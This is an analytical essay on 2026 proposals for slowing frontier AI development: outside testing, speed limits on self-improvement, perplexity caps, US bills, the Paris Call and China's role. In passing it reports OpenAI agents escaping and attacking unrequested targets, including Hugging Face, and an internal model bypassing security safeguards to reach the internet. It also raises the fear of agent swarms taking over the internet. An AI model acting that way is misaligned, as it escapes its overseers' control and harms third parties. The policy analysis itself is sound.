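The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real labs release new AI systems every few months and copy one another. It also leaves out customers who might avoid an unsafe product and governments that might ban one. But it does explain why a careful lab might take fewer safety precautions even if its leaders would much rather not.

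### From aircraft tests to a speed limit

Dario Amodei's proposals became stricter over the year. In June he compared powerful AI models to aircraft, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wanted independent testers to examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism.

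A threshold based on computing power would spare small developers and give followers some room to catch up, but it is hard to know where to set it. Kaplan says Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold at that level would not have covered those models.

Amodei also writes in the June essay that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI officials use against them. This would spread power directly, making Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer a legal right, though only in disputes with the state.

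On 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reports that it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the option of slowing down later and weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Some of the signers run labs and could have slowed their own work, so their request for government help suggests that they took the prisoner's dilemma seriously.

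By September, Amodei wanted the labs to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps.

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks.
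2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because the law makes some kinds of cooperation between competitors difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An agreement may have to protect these advantages, since the leading labs won't join one that they expect to lose from. But a startup or a country outside the agreement would gain no ground on the leaders, because they would still be ahead when it ended.

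#### Which companies have delayed training?

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

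Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

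These delays show that a lab can slow down a little without an agreement. But Anthropic slowed down just after Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index, when waiting would hurt it least, and OpenAI slowed down after a serious failure. A lab in third place with no recent failure would find it harder to explain a delay to its investors.

#### How much would a 90-day wait change?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would combine risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to control the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training, including training of models that a lab never releases.

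Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei said it might grow. OpenAI released its last two flagship models about 77 days apart. If a lab finished a new frontier model every 77 days, a 14-day wait would leave it 63 days to use each model for research before the next arrived. A 60-day wait would leave 17 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none, so the lab would always do its research with an older model.

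AI would still speed up research if labs used older models instead of their newest ones. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. A lab that used its previous model would presumably lose only part of that gain.

A slowdown could help followers catch up if the law, like Anthropic's wait, applied only to models that advance the frontier. A lab in third place could then use its newest model straight away and narrow the gap. The leader might also sell its new model during the wait, and rivals could then use it for their own research before the leader did. Anthropic's limits on Fable's help with frontier AI research would partly prevent this, but they also make it harder for anyone to catch up.

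### A limit on how well AI predicts text

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limits over time. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Jakub Pachocki had suggested measuring the limits partly by perplexity.

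Perplexity is calculated from the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*_N, the perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/N). For example, if a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

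This gives labs a number they can measure before a model has learned to act as an agent. The proposed limits would last until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four problems that Pachocki himself named. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs, and they don't show which dangerous tasks a model can do. They also miss advances made outside pre-training, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach.

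Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures but arguing that perplexity is easy to game. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so limiting it would also encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then use them all at once when the limit was relaxed, causing progress to jump.

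Larsen and colleagues give an example of how a lab could game a limit based on perplexity. The lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text very badly, so its perplexity would make it seem less capable than it was. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be better than nothing, but worse than other ways of slowing down.

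Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

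A follower could catch up under this kind of limit. If the leader slowed to 52% of its normal speed and a lab three months behind continued at full speed, the gap would close in about six months, provided the follower didn't reach the limit first. But in the race model, when everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. So a slowdown that spread power by closing the gap would also give the leader its strongest reason to cheat.

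Publishing perplexity has a similar drawback because it gives rivals a clearer view of one another. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. A lab can't check whether others are keeping a promise without knowing something about their models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three other things: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would monitor the figures. These measures relate more directly to Amodei's worry that AI could improve itself faster than people can follow. But they would be harder to turn into one limit, because labs could dispute what counts as research done by AI.

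### Two bills and a declaration

In his essays, Amodei calls for stricter rules than those in a bill his company was circulating privately. Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

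There is a decent case for involving a court, because officials cut off Fable in June without giving detailed reasons. But waiting until a catastrophe is imminent could be too late. The leaked bill also fits poorly with Amodei's November essay, where he says a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new wording will be better evidence of what the company wants than either essay.

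Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) criticizes its breadth. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

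The Act is the only proposal here that would reliably stop the leading American developers from extending their lead. It would not necessarily reduce their power relative to other Americans, because a pause would also stop their domestic rivals from catching up. Casar's narrower ban might suit those rivals better, because they could continue ordinary research while the leader couldn't use its better model to extend its lead.

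On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The warnings could be useful, but the Call can't do much to slow the race without the two missing governments and two missing companies, which are so important to it.

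The proposals would distribute control quite differently.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Who would measure | Who could block a model | Could a follower catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | Nobody until the tools exist | Nobody | It depends on the tools |
| Amodei's aircraft-style tests | Developers above a computing threshold | A government agency or authorised testers | The government | Yes, if it could pay for the tests |
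| Anthropic's leaked bill | Frontier developers | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Yes |
| Amodei's November plan | Frontier labs | Outside testers and evaluators inside labs | The government, even during training | Yes, if only leading models had to wait |
| OpenAI's limits | Labs that agreed to them | The labs, unless outsiders checked | Each lab, by keeping its promise | Yes, up to the limit |
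| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers in the US | Presumably the new department | The government | Mostly outside the US |
| Paris Call | Signers, voluntarily | Outside testers in some cases | Nobody | Yes |

### Are the leaders writing rules for themselves?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was seeking rules that would serve its own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable. If the tests, assessments and resident evaluators cost a lab $50 million a year, a new competitor might struggle to pay. Anthropic could easily pay, because it raised more than $80 billion when it sold shares in November.

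Amodei could reply that a computing threshold would exempt most startups. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would probably ask for compliance to shield it from that liability. Congress could weaken the charge further by making large labs pay for small labs' testing.

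Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that the company asking for a slowdown was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown is more attractive to the company in the lead. This doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the pace.

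On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also point out that in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

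In his November essay, Amodei describes the theory behind Anthropic's approach, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

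Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but points out that a lab can set a good example without being in the lead. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. If he is right, other labs could copy Anthropic's practices faithfully and still be unsafe.

Anthropic announced its training delay and 14-day wait less than two weeks after the statement. These measures answer part of the criticism, because the company is now giving up some time. But both promises are voluntary, and in February Anthropic showed it was willing to drop promises of that kind. Signers who want faster AI and those who want a halt presumably disagree about what the law should say, but neither group has much reason to let Anthropic write it.

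### Would China have to agree?

Zuckerberg's argument against even a month's delay depends on how big the American lead is. If the best Chinese open model is about three months behind, as Raschka calculated, a one-month delay would use up about a third of it. Several such delays could use up the whole lead, so his argument is much stronger against an open-ended delay than against a short one.

Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait also wouldn't directly delay releases, because a lab could sell a new model while it waited to use it for research. But later models would probably arrive more slowly, which could help Chinese developers catch up over a year or two.

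Amodei's plan is not entirely conditional on China. The September essay says that labs and governments need not take the three steps strictly in order. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei's answer is that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The other ways are mainly tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

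His offer to China is not very attractive, because he wants its government to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps limiting its access to chips. Xi Jinping's July speech suggests that Beijing has some interest in an agreement on loss of control, but Beijing has good reason to refuse one that would keep Chinese labs in second place. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would require much less of either side.

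Companies might also break the agreement. Liu expressed doubt about DeepSeek's voluntary safety promises in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and that doubt applies equally to American labs. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre, but to check a perplexity limit they would need access to unreleased models, and governments that suspect each other of spying may not allow it.

A slowdown by American labs alone could also push more of DeepSeek's models into its strictest release grade. China would gain power relative to the United States, but people elsewhere might be able to download fewer of China's best models.
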